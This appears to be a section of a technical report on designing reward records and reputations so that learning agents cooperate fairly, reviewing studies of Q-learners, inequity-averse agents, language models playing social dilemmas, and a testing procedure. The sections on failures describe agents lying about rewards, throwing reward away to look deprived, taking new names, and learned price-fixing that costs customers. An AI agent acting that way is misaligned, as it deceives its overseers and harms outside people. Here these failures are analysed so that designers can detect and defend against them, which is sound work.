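Longer recall can only raise the selected minimum or leave it unchanged, provided the other settings stay the same. The proof is short. An agent that remembers one more round can ignore it, so every equilibrium available with the shorter recall is still available, and having more options cannot lower the best minimum. In the prisoner's dilemma, remembering one round already allows patient agents to get close to 3 each, so further recall has little to add. (Among competing firms, the same selection leads to higher prices.)

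The result does not apply to ordinary Q-learners, which explore at the same rate whether they are doing well or badly. It also does not show how long the agents take to reach the selected equilibrium. That equilibrium is fair only if all agents use the same f. An agent whose f gives lower values explores more, which pushes the group towards equilibria that give that agent higher rewards. An owner could therefore gain by giving its agent such an f.

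### Fair offers from patient learners

In the ultimatum game, ordinary Q-learners can reach fair offers without a public reputation or altered rewards. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two agents repeatedly divide one unit of money, alternating between proposer and responder. The proposer offered 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder chose one of the same three numbers as its threshold, the least it would accept. Each agent's state was the previous round's offer and threshold, and it kept a separate Q-table for each role.

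With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the agents mostly ended up offering and demanding half. The low offer was also stable, and each pair settled on one outcome or the other. In further tests, fair choices made up about 80% of the total when the low offer was 0.25 and roughly half when it was 0.45.

Early random play favors the fair offer of 0.5. A proposer facing a responder that picks its threshold at random earns 0.33 on average by offering 0.5, compared with 0.23 by offering 0.3 and 0.2 by offering 0.8. Responders that demand 0.8 get the fewest deals and soon stop demanding it. After about 60,000 rounds, the agents reach a deal nearly every time.

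Patient responders then have a reason to refuse low offers. Suppose one agent is always the responder, and the proposer raises a low offer, l, to 0.5 after a single refusal. The responder loses l once and gains 0.5 − l in every later round, so refusing is worthwhile if γ is above 2l. The threshold is 0.6 for an offer of 0.3 and 0.9 for an offer of 0.45. This fits the finding that mildly unfair offers are the hardest to eliminate.

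Other settings worked badly. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, responders accepted low offers because they gave later rounds almost no weight. With η = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, a single round overwrote most of what an agent had learned, and play shifted between fair, low and mixed outcomes. When agents learned fast and gave later rounds little weight, responders accepted any offer and proposers chose almost at random.

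The results were similar when each agent kept the same role. This is stronger evidence because low offers would then have given one agent 0.7 and the other 0.3 in every round. On a ring of 50 agents, more than 80% of choices were fair. But the agents had no option between 0.3 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.8, so they might not settle on exactly half if they could choose any offer. They also needed a lot of practice, since Zheng and colleagues measured the outcomes only after 100 million rounds.

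### Putting the record in the reward

Including a record of past rewards in the state lets an agent respond to the past without changing its goal. Designers often put the record in the training reward instead, which changes the goal.

Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and its training reward is its payoff minus half of any lead it has over its partner. Defecting against a cooperator gives the agent a payoff of 5 and its partner 0, so the agent's reward is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 it would get for cooperating. The agent will therefore cooperate with a cooperator even if they never meet again and neither remembers anything. But defecting would still give it a higher payoff, so an owner who retrained it on payoff alone would get a defector.

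Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, applied this idea to games with many steps. Agents in such games rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so the comparison uses a discounted sum of each agent's past rewards, e, which every agent can see:

e_i ← γλe_i + r_i.

This is the discounted sum described earlier, with a past-discount factor of γλ. In a group of N agents, agent i then learns from the reward

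u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0),

where the sums run over all the other agents j. The number α sets the penalty for being behind and β the penalty for being ahead. The values that worked best were α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one of five agents has a record of 10 and the others have 6, the leader loses 0.2 per step and each of the others loses 5.

The two penalties helped in different games. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, five agents with a penalty for being ahead learned to cooperate, and two of them did most of the cleaning. A penalty for being behind did not help. In Harvest, where agents must leave some apples so that more will grow, the penalty for being behind worked better, even if only one agent in five had it. That agent fined the others for taking too much. Each fine reduced its own reward by 1 and its target's by 50, and the group lost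 a great deal of reward this way.

Both penalties worked by giving agents quick feedback about harm that would otherwise appear much later. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

The paper describes the agents with a penalty for being ahead as "quite exploitable", because cooperation lasted only if most of the group had the penalty. A test with two agents in separate rooms shows that the penalty changed the agents' goals. One agent had all the apples and could press a button to send its remaining apples to the other. Ordinary learners never had reason to press it, but agents with a penalty for being ahead did so fairly often, although it could only reduce their payoff.

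Altering one agent's reward can make cooperation worthwhile for a partner whose reward is unaltered. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, trained agents called Reciprocators. A Reciprocator keeps a balance of how much its partner's actions have raised or lowered its expected return, minus its own effect on the partner's. At each step, its reward includes a bonus equal to this balance multiplied by the effect of its latest action on the partner. It therefore earns a bonus of 2 for helping the partner by 1 when the balance is 2, or for harming the partner by 1 when the balance is −2.

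In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, two ordinary learners averaged −1.98. When an ordinary learner was paired with a Reciprocator, it averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator averaged −1.03. The ordinary learner was still maximising its own payoff, and it cooperated because its partner returned both help and harm. The Reciprocator influenced its partner much as a steering agent does, but it learned how to do so.

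### Estimated rewards and shared burdens

Mohamed and colleagues also put the record in the training objective of their agents, which estimate the others' rewards using a model of their own. One version used the inequity penalties of Hughes and colleagues and counted the rewards each agent could expect in future. In Clean Up with five agents, this version collected 1,353 apples per episode, and the poorest agent got 251. Agents that compared true past rewards collected 964, and the poorest got 96.

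The gain probably came from counting expected rewards, not from hiding the true ones. But when each agent could see only its own surroundings, counting expected rewards led the group to collect nothing. In that setting, the agents were estimating one another's expected rewards from parts of the map they had little experience of.

The lever game, Escape Room, separates the state from the reward more clearly. Three of five agents must each lose 1 at the lever so that the other two can gain 10 each. With the lasting ledger, the agents shared this burden in most runs, but the group earned only about three quarters of the maximum.

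The agents lost the rest because they could not agree on whose turn it was. Each of the five pulled the lever at the first step with probability 0.35. Exactly three of them pulled it 18% of the time, the same rate as if they had chosen independently. Mohamed and colleagues then let each agent's policy see how far ahead or behind it was, but the group's total rose only from 13.52 to 13.53 out of 17. Replacing the agents' private estimates with one accurate, shared ledger did not help either.

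A rule such as "the three agents furthest ahead pull the lever" would have solved the problem, but an agent must know its rank to follow it. Knowing only how far ahead or behind it is may not be enough.

### Language models given a history

Language models can play such games without being trained on them, so they offer another way to test whether a record leads agents to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six model agents, each told to maximise its own points, in four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

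In the repetition condition, agents kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds. In the two reputation conditions, they met new partners each round and saw those partners' last three rounds. The fuller reputation condition also showed the histories of the partners' earlier partners. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if all agents defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate.

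| Model | Single round | Repetition | Reputation | Reputation with partners' histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
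| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium in all three conditions with a history, so the differences between these conditions reflect how the models played. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium in all three. Every model did worse when given extra information about its partners' partners. The stricter reputation norms need this information to excuse justified refusals.

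In the reputation conditions, the models punished defectors, defecting 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they did not reward cooperators, and cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma with reputation, the models cooperated more when the history was shorter and when the game was less likely to continue. The result for the chance of continuing is the opposite of what the theory predicts, which suggests that the models were not calculating the value of a good reputation.

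Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. When the same partners played together repeatedly, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99, so cooperative models can outcompete the others under these conditions, although the models did not learn anything. Binding arrangements had higher starting payoffs, at 0.70 when a mediator acted for the agents and 0.80 with enforceable contracts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better with reputations.

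### Choosing the training settings

The discount factor γ should be well above the threshold at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium, because the gap in value between the best action and the next best is then large enough that learning errors don't change which one the agent prefers. But γ should also match the agent's real situation. If the game will end after each round with probability 0.6, an agent trained at γ = 0.9 will cooperate when defecting would earn it more reward. Raising γ in training then changes the agent's goal, much as a fairness bonus does.

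A small learning rate keeps one unlucky round from erasing what an agent learned earlier. An experience loses half its weight in the estimate after about 7 further updates at η = 0.1 and after 69 at η = 0.01. At η = 0.9, a single update removes 90% of its weight. Slow learning requires long training and does not guarantee cooperation, since the ten learners in Anastassacos and colleagues' study used η = 0.01 and still defected.

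Exploration limits which punishments are practical. If two agents using grim trigger each act at random in 1% of rounds, one of them will defect by chance after about 100 rounds on average, and cooperation will end permanently. A rule that lets an agent make up for a defection, such as a Smale plan with a slope of 1/2, is a better target for training.

Agents should recall enough past rounds to support the intended equilibrium. Those that learn from tables have good reason to recall no more than that, because each extra round multiplies the number of histories they must learn about. Wang and Wu's result that longer recall never hurts the worst-off agent applies only once learning is complete. A record of any length must include the agent's own standing.

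Seeding has the best support among methods that leave the learners' rewards unchanged. A designer could reasonably start by making a fifth of the population fixed agents that all reward and punish in the same way. The designer can then replace these agents with learners and continue training to see whether cooperation lasts.

Another option is to train all the agents with a fairness bonus and then remove it, so that they begin learning from their real payoffs near the intended equilibrium. None of these studies tested that sequence. It could work only if the bonus had taught the agents to punish defection as well as to cooperate, because an agent that tries defecting against unconditional cooperators has an incentive to continue.

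## Testing the scheme and the ways it fails

Agents that cooperate at the end of training have usually met only the partners they trained with. A new agent may find ways to profit that the trained agents never tried. For some of these, it could falsify its record of past rewards, deliberately lower the rewards it shows, or abandon it.

### Lying about rewards

Suppose a controller gives one unit per step to whichever of two agents has the lower record, and relies on the agents to report their gains. If agent A reports only half of each unit and B reports all of its gains, the controller keeps their records level by giving A two units for every one it gives B, so A gets two thirds of the total. In general, an agent that reports a fraction r of its gains while the other reports everything gets 1/(1 + r) of the units.

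The same lie defeats a Smale plan. Against the slope-1/2 plan, a player that always defects averages 1.89. If it reports a payoff of 2 whenever it exploits the user and gets 5, each exploitation raises the user's balance by 0.5 instead of 3.5, and the user cooperates in two rounds out of three. The defector then averages 3.67, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the user could catch this lie, because whenever it receives 0, its partner receives 5. In larger games, one agent's reward may reveal little about another's. A designer can still compare reports with something harder to fake, such as the number of units delivered. An agent that keeps reporting less gain per unit than the others is worth investigating, although it may really benefit less.

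The simplest remedy is to record what each agent receives instead of what it reports gaining. The controller then has to treat a unit as equally valuable to everyone. Audits avoid that assumption but cost money. In the first example, lying gains A one sixth of a unit per step. If one step in 100 is audited and an audit always exposes the lie, the fine must exceed 16.7 units to deter lying, and an honest agent with a faulty sensor might have to pay it too.

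### Throwing reward away to look deprived

An agent can also lower its record by hiding or destroying reward. Suppose two agents share 100 units and a controller equalises their recorded totals, so each would normally get 50. If A hides 10 units from its record, the controller splits the other 90 evenly and A ends up with 55. If A destroys 10 units instead, both agents end up with 45, so A is worse off because the controller makes up only half of the loss.

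An agent can gain by destroying reward when a small difference between records decides who gets something large. For example, suppose two agents each earn 1 per step, and every 50 steps the one with the lower record receives a prize worth 10. With a past-discount γ_p of 0.9, a prize adds less than 0.1 to the winner's record by the time of the next one. That is just enough to make the agents take turns, so each gets an average of 5 per prize.

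Now A throws away its reward in the last step before each prize. Its record falls by 1, which more than cancels what is left of its previous prize. A wins every time, for a net gain of 9 per prize, and B gets nothing. If B does the same, A has to throw away more to stay behind, and the two can end up destroying much of the prizes' value.

The sign of this trick is that an agent's reward drops just before each allocation and recovers straight afterwards. A longer memory removes the gain from it. With γ_p = 0.999, most of the last prize is still on A's record 50 steps later, so A would have to give up ten rewards to win a prize worth ten. But a memory this long brings back the latecomer problem.

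Another remedy is a weighted lottery in which each agent's chance of the prize is, say, 50% plus 5 percentage points for every point its record is below the other agent's. Throwing away 1 point then adds only 0.5 to A's expected prize. But the lottery compensates for real misfortune more slowly, since an agent that is three points behind through no fault of its own wins the next prize only 65% of the time.

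### Dropping a bad record for a new name

An agent with a bad record may be able to leave and return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed how this affects cooperation. In their model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of new players arrive. Everyone can see the history of every name.

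If names are permanent, defecting for one round against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round is enough to sustain fair play. But if agents can change names at will, a cheat can collect the payoff of 2, take a new name and be trusted as a newcomer.

One answer is to make newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with veterans, but a veteran defects against a newcomer with probability q. Cheating gains a veteran 1. The cheat is still in the game for the next round with probability 1 − α, and as a newcomer it then expects to earn q(2 − α) less than a veteran. It loses 2 whenever a veteran exploits it, and it misses the chance to exploit newcomers itself. Cheating therefore does not pay if

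(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

With α = 0.1, veterans must defect against newcomers about 58% of the time, which lowers the average payoff from 1 to 0.95 per round. The loss looks small because it occurs entirely in the newcomers' first round. It grows with turnover, and at α = 0.2 the average payoff is 0.89.

Friedman and Resnick prove that when mistakes are rare but the population is large, no equilibrium achieves much more cooperation than paying dues does, even though it seems wasteful to punish newcomers who have done nothing wrong. The players could instead trust newcomers unless a veteran misbehaved in the previous round. But in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so newcomers would nearly always be under suspicion anyway.

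A designer can look for names that disappear soon after a defection while a similar number of new ones appear. An entry fee makes changing names expensive without the need to mistreat newcomers, but it works badly if players value money differently. Friedman and Resnick consider wealthy players who care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. With α = 0.1, the fee must be at least 111 to deter the wealthy from cheating, but a poor player can expect to gain only 10 from its whole time in the game, so the fee would keep all the poor players out.

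They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks who is applying but signs the new identifier without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Members can then stay anonymous and still trust newcomers who have one. But somebody must verify that each applicant is a separate person, and the intermediary might still match identifiers to people by watching when new ones first appear.

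Extra names are useful even to an agent with a good record. If ten agents share a resource equally and one of them registers twice, it gets two shares out of eleven. Extra names can also distort the fairness measure. Suppose one agent has 8 units and another has 2. If the first splits its holdings evenly among four names, the designer sees five agents with 2 units each and no inequality. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues prove in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) that many popular measures, including the Gini coefficient, have this weakness. Measures that resist false names exist, but they cannot assess inequality in as much detail.

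### A last round that everyone can foresee

Two agents play exactly three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Nothing they do in the third round can affect how they are treated later, so both defect. Since they will defect in the third round whatever happens in the second, they have no reason to cooperate in the second either. The same argument applies to the first. They get 3 points each instead of the 9 they would get by cooperating in every round.

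The table shows the same process from the point of view of an agent whose partner plays grim trigger but plans to start defecting at a certain round, even if nobody has defected by then.

| Partner plans to defect from | Best reply is to defect from | Total for the best reply | Total for copying the partner's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Round 3 | 11 | 9 |
| Round 3 | Round 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Round 2 | Round 1 | 7 | 5 |
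| Round 1 | Round 1 | 3 | 3 |

Each agent can gain 2 points by defecting one round before its partner, until both defect from the start. Learning agents may shift toward earlier defection in this way during training. If they do, cooperation will drop near the end of each game, and the drop will start earlier as training continues.

An agent that isn't told the round number can still use its running total of rewards to tell when the game is about to end. If it always earns 3 per round, a total of 27 shows that nine rounds have passed. A discounted sum of rewards soon levels off and then gives little information about the round number.

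Designers can avoid a known last round by ending the game at random. The chance of another round must be high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. But some games will be very short and others very long, which may not suit tasks with a real deadline.

Another remedy is to include some partners that are committed to grim trigger even in the last round. Suppose a share p of partners are of this kind and all the others always defect. Over N rounds, an agent that cooperates until the last round, unless its partner defects first, earns 2(N − 1) more than an agent that always defects if its partner is committed, and 1 less if its partner is a defector. Cooperating first is better if p is above 1/(2N − 1), which is 20% for three rounds and less than 3% for twenty. The drawback is that the other agents exploit the committed ones in the last round.

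An agent that knows when it will leave has a last round, even if the game continues without it. It would still have a reason to behave well in that round if it could sell its name on leaving. Marvel and Ye (2008) model this in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, using firms whose customers judge them by past performance. In the model, firms capture the full value of their reputation when they sell it, but good performance earns them less while they are active. If they discount the future, all of them are worse off than if nobody could sell.

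### Reputations that wear out

A good reputation can also fade in a game with no end. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proved this for a long-lived player whose partners see only imperfect evidence of its behaviour. One of the paper's examples fits a seller who serves a different customer each round. The seller's payoff is listed first.

| | Customer trusts | Customer is wary |
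|---|---|---|
| **Careful work** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Careless work** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Careless work always earns the seller 1 more than careful work, so in a single meeting the customer is wary and both get 1. Suppose customers think the seller might be someone who always works carefully, but they can see only whether the result is good, not how the work was done. Suppose also that the chance of a good result is 90% after careful work and 30% after careless work.

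This uncertainty helps the seller at first. A patient seller can average close to 2 by building a reputation for care, because customers who see good results come to trust the seller.

The better a seller's reputation, the less each result changes it. Suppose customers expect any seller who is not committed to careful work to be careless. If they are 50% sure that a seller is committed, one bad result lowers that to 12.5%. If they are 99.9% sure, one bad result lowers it only to 99.3%. A seller with an excellent reputation therefore loses almost nothing by doing one careless job. An uncommitted seller will do more of them, and over a long enough time customers will learn from the results that it is not committed.

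Cripps and colleagues show that in every equilibrium, customers eventually learn that such a seller is not committed to careful work. The same result holds for a reputation for any behavior that would not be an equilibrium in a single round. It depends on customers having only imperfect evidence of how the seller behaved. If they could see the work itself, the first careless job would expose the seller, and fear of exposure could keep the seller careful forever.

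Cooperation can still last if customers respond to results instead of their beliefs about the seller's character. In one equilibrium of the example, the seller works carefully half the time. Customers always trust it after a good result but often don't after a bad one. A very patient seller averages about 1.83, almost as much as with a perfect reputation. Customers average only 1.5, half what they would get from an always careful seller.

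This failure is easy to miss because early results look good. In long runs, an agent lapses more often as its good record grows, much as a partner can use its good record with a CCC agent to get away with lapses. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need a continual source of new doubt, such as the chance that a different kind of seller has taken over the business. A fading record has a similar effect because the latest result always carries a fixed share of the weight. In both cases, an honest agent must keep proving itself and will sometimes suffer for bad luck.

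### Showing earnings instead of actions

Even an accurate record can discourage cooperation among people, depending on what it shows. In *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments*, Nikiforakis (2010) found that people cooperated significantly less when they saw what others in their group had earned than when they saw what the others had contributed, even though the incentives were the same in both cases.

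In *Contribution and Payoff Feedback in Public Good Experiments with Punishment*, Nikiforakis describes an experiment of this kind in which 48 students in Britain played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each round, everyone received 20 units and chose how many to put into a common fund. Each unit in the fund paid 0.4 to every member, so contributing one unit cost the giver 0.6 and brought the group 1.6. Members could then pay 1 unit to take 2 away from another member.

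Half the groups saw a list of contributions before deciding whom to punish, and half saw a list of earnings. Members could work out either list from the other. For example, if four members contribute 20, 10, 10 and 0, they earn 16, 26, 26 and 36. But a list of contributions draws attention to the most generous member, while a list of earnings makes the member who gave nothing look the most successful.

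Groups that saw contributions kept giving about half of their units. Groups that saw earnings started slightly higher but gave less in every round after the second. They also earned less money, £8.60 on average compared with £10.60. The evidence is modest because there were only six groups of each kind and the difference in contributions was significant only at the 10% level.

Showing people earnings did have one advantage. When they saw earnings, 22% of punishments hit someone who had given at least as much as the punisher, compared with 34% when they saw contributions.

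In *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, Fiala and Suetens (2017) combined data from 71 studies of contributions to a common fund and 18 studies of competing firms. They found that showing everyone's earnings reduced cooperation in both settings, whereas showing people's choices tended to increase contributions.

In markets, this may happen because people copy whoever earns the most. Suppose four firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. If each makes 15 units, the price is 40 and each earns 585. One firm then raises its output to 20. The price falls to 35, the larger firm earns 680 and the others earn 510 each. The others would therefore copy the larger firm, but if all four make 20 units, each earns only 380. Further rounds of copying push output up until the price equals the cost and nobody makes a profit.

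One of the market experiments that prompted Nikiforakis's work used these costs and prices. Students played in groups of four for 40 rounds, with six groups in each condition. Total output is 79 in the single-round equilibrium, and profits fall to zero at 99. After the first five rounds, total output averaged 84 in groups that knew how the market worked and saw their rivals' combined output, and 91 in groups that also saw each rival's output and profit.

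The effect may not last. In *From imitation to collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015) had people play a similar game for 1,200 rounds. The players did not know how profits depended on output, but they saw what each firm produced and earned. Competition was fierce within 50 rounds. Output began to fall only after about 100 rounds, so an experiment of 40 or 50 rounds would have missed the change. Output eventually dropped far below the single-round equilibrium, which means the players were keeping prices high together.

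These results come from people, and a learning agent that cares only about its own reward has no obvious reason to envy a high earner. But some training methods involve copying. If a designer repeatedly replaces low-earning policies with copies of high-earning ones from the same group, the four-firm example applies directly. A useful check is to train the same agents twice, once with a record of actions and once with a record of earnings, and compare the results.

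Recording actions avoids the problem, but only if someone can see them. When individual actions are hard to observe, agents can respond to the group's total instead. Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested this with people who saw the total accurately but had unreliable information about each member's contribution. Groups cooperated more when they could commit in advance to punishing everyone if the total fell short than when members punished each other individually. The drawback is that punishing everyone also hurts those who contributed in full.

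### Fair to each other at the customers' expense

Records can also sustain unwanted cooperation. In the four-firm market, the firms cooperate by restricting output, which keeps prices high. A firm gains in a single round by producing more, but its rivals can respond by producing more in later rounds. If the firms are patient and can see each other's output, this threat can keep prices high in the same way that grim trigger sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

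The table compares the single-round equilibrium with full cooperation between the firms. The customers' gain is the most they were willing to pay minus what they paid.

| | Price | Profit per firm | Total profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-round equilibrium | 20.8 | 392 | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| Full cooperation between firms | 50.5 | 613 | 2,450 | 1,225 |

Cooperation is at least as good as competition by every fairness measure that counts only the firms. The firms earn the same profit as each other in both cases, and the worst-off firm's profit and Nash welfare are higher under cooperation. But while the firms together gain 882 from cooperating, their customers lose 1,911.

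Learning programs can come to fix prices without anyone telling them to. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues cite simulations that Calvano and co-authors published in 2020 as evidence that pricing programs can settle on high prices by rewarding and punishing each other. Their own proof that Q-learners can stay at a cooperative equilibrium applies to price-fixing as much as to any other kind of cooperation.

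Wang and Wu go further for learners that explore less when they are doing well. They show that if firms compete by choosing how much to produce, are patient enough, remember enough and observe each other accurately enough, suitable learning settings lead every firm to earn more than in the single-round equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their profits can come as close as desired to those of a monopoly. The learning rule favours the worst-off agent, but only the firms count as agents, so this fairness does not extend to their customers.

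Tests of cooperation can hide the same problem. In the traveller's dilemma, one of the games that Tewolde and colleagues used with language models, the score rises when two players avoid undercutting each other, but whether that is desirable depends on who pays the higher price.

A designer can test whether a record is keeping prices up by forcing one agent to cut its price for a single round. If the others respond by cutting theirs and prices later return to their old level, the agents are probably punishing price cuts. The designer can also retrain the agents without the record and see whether prices fall. Withholding rivals' past prices and profits is a direct remedy, but it also stops agents from using that information for legitimate cooperation, such as sharing the work during a shortage.

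### A procedure for testing

The main test is whether a selfish agent can do better than the agents it joins. The designer freezes the trained policies, turns off random exploration and replaces one agent with a new learner that receives only its own reward. The gain is the new agent's return minus the return of the policy it replaced. In an approximate equilibrium, as Wang and Wu use the term, no agent can gain more than a small amount ε from any starting state. The test should therefore begin from many records, including long histories of good conduct and of bad conduct.

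A small measured gain is weak evidence if the new agent is a poor learner. If there are few possible records, the designer can calculate the best reply exactly, because the other agents' policies are fixed. Otherwise, it helps to test the new agent first on a scheme with a known weakness. For example, an agent that cannot find the low, steady rate of cheating that a CCC agent tolerates may miss other weaknesses too. The new agent should also be able to do whatever a real agent could, such as misreport its reward, discard part of it or return under a new name.

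The designer needs enough games to distinguish a real gain from luck. If the return has a standard deviation of 20 across games, detecting a gain of 1 at two standard errors takes about 3,200 games with the new agent and 3,200 with the old one.

Two variations can catch failures that the main test can miss. In the first, the frozen agents receive records taken at random from other games. If they behave as before, they are cooperating regardless of the record, and a selfish agent can probably exploit them. In the second, two new agents train at once, because an arrangement that deters one cheat may not deter two.

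The designer can then repeat the measurements under different conditions:

1. Add errors to the rewards, the records and the actions, one at a time and in increasing amounts, and note when cooperation breaks down. Some rules, such as the Smale plan based on the diagonal, fail at the first error.
2. Change the length of the game. Run some games for ten times as long as in training, and announce the last round in others. A fall in cooperation just before the end suggests unravelling, while a slow decline over a long run suggests that reputations are fading or that running totals have grown beyond what the agents saw in training.
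3. Introduce newcomers after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Some should be honest, and others should be cheats returning under new names. Compare what each kind earns with what the existing agents earn. If nobody can tell the two kinds apart, they will receive the same treatment, so the designer must decide how much honest newcomers should pay to keep cheats from returning.
4. List everyone the agents' actions affect, including people who are not part of the game, and measure how well they do with and without the record. Report their gains and losses separately from those of the agents, because a combined total can hide a group that pays for everyone else's cooperation.
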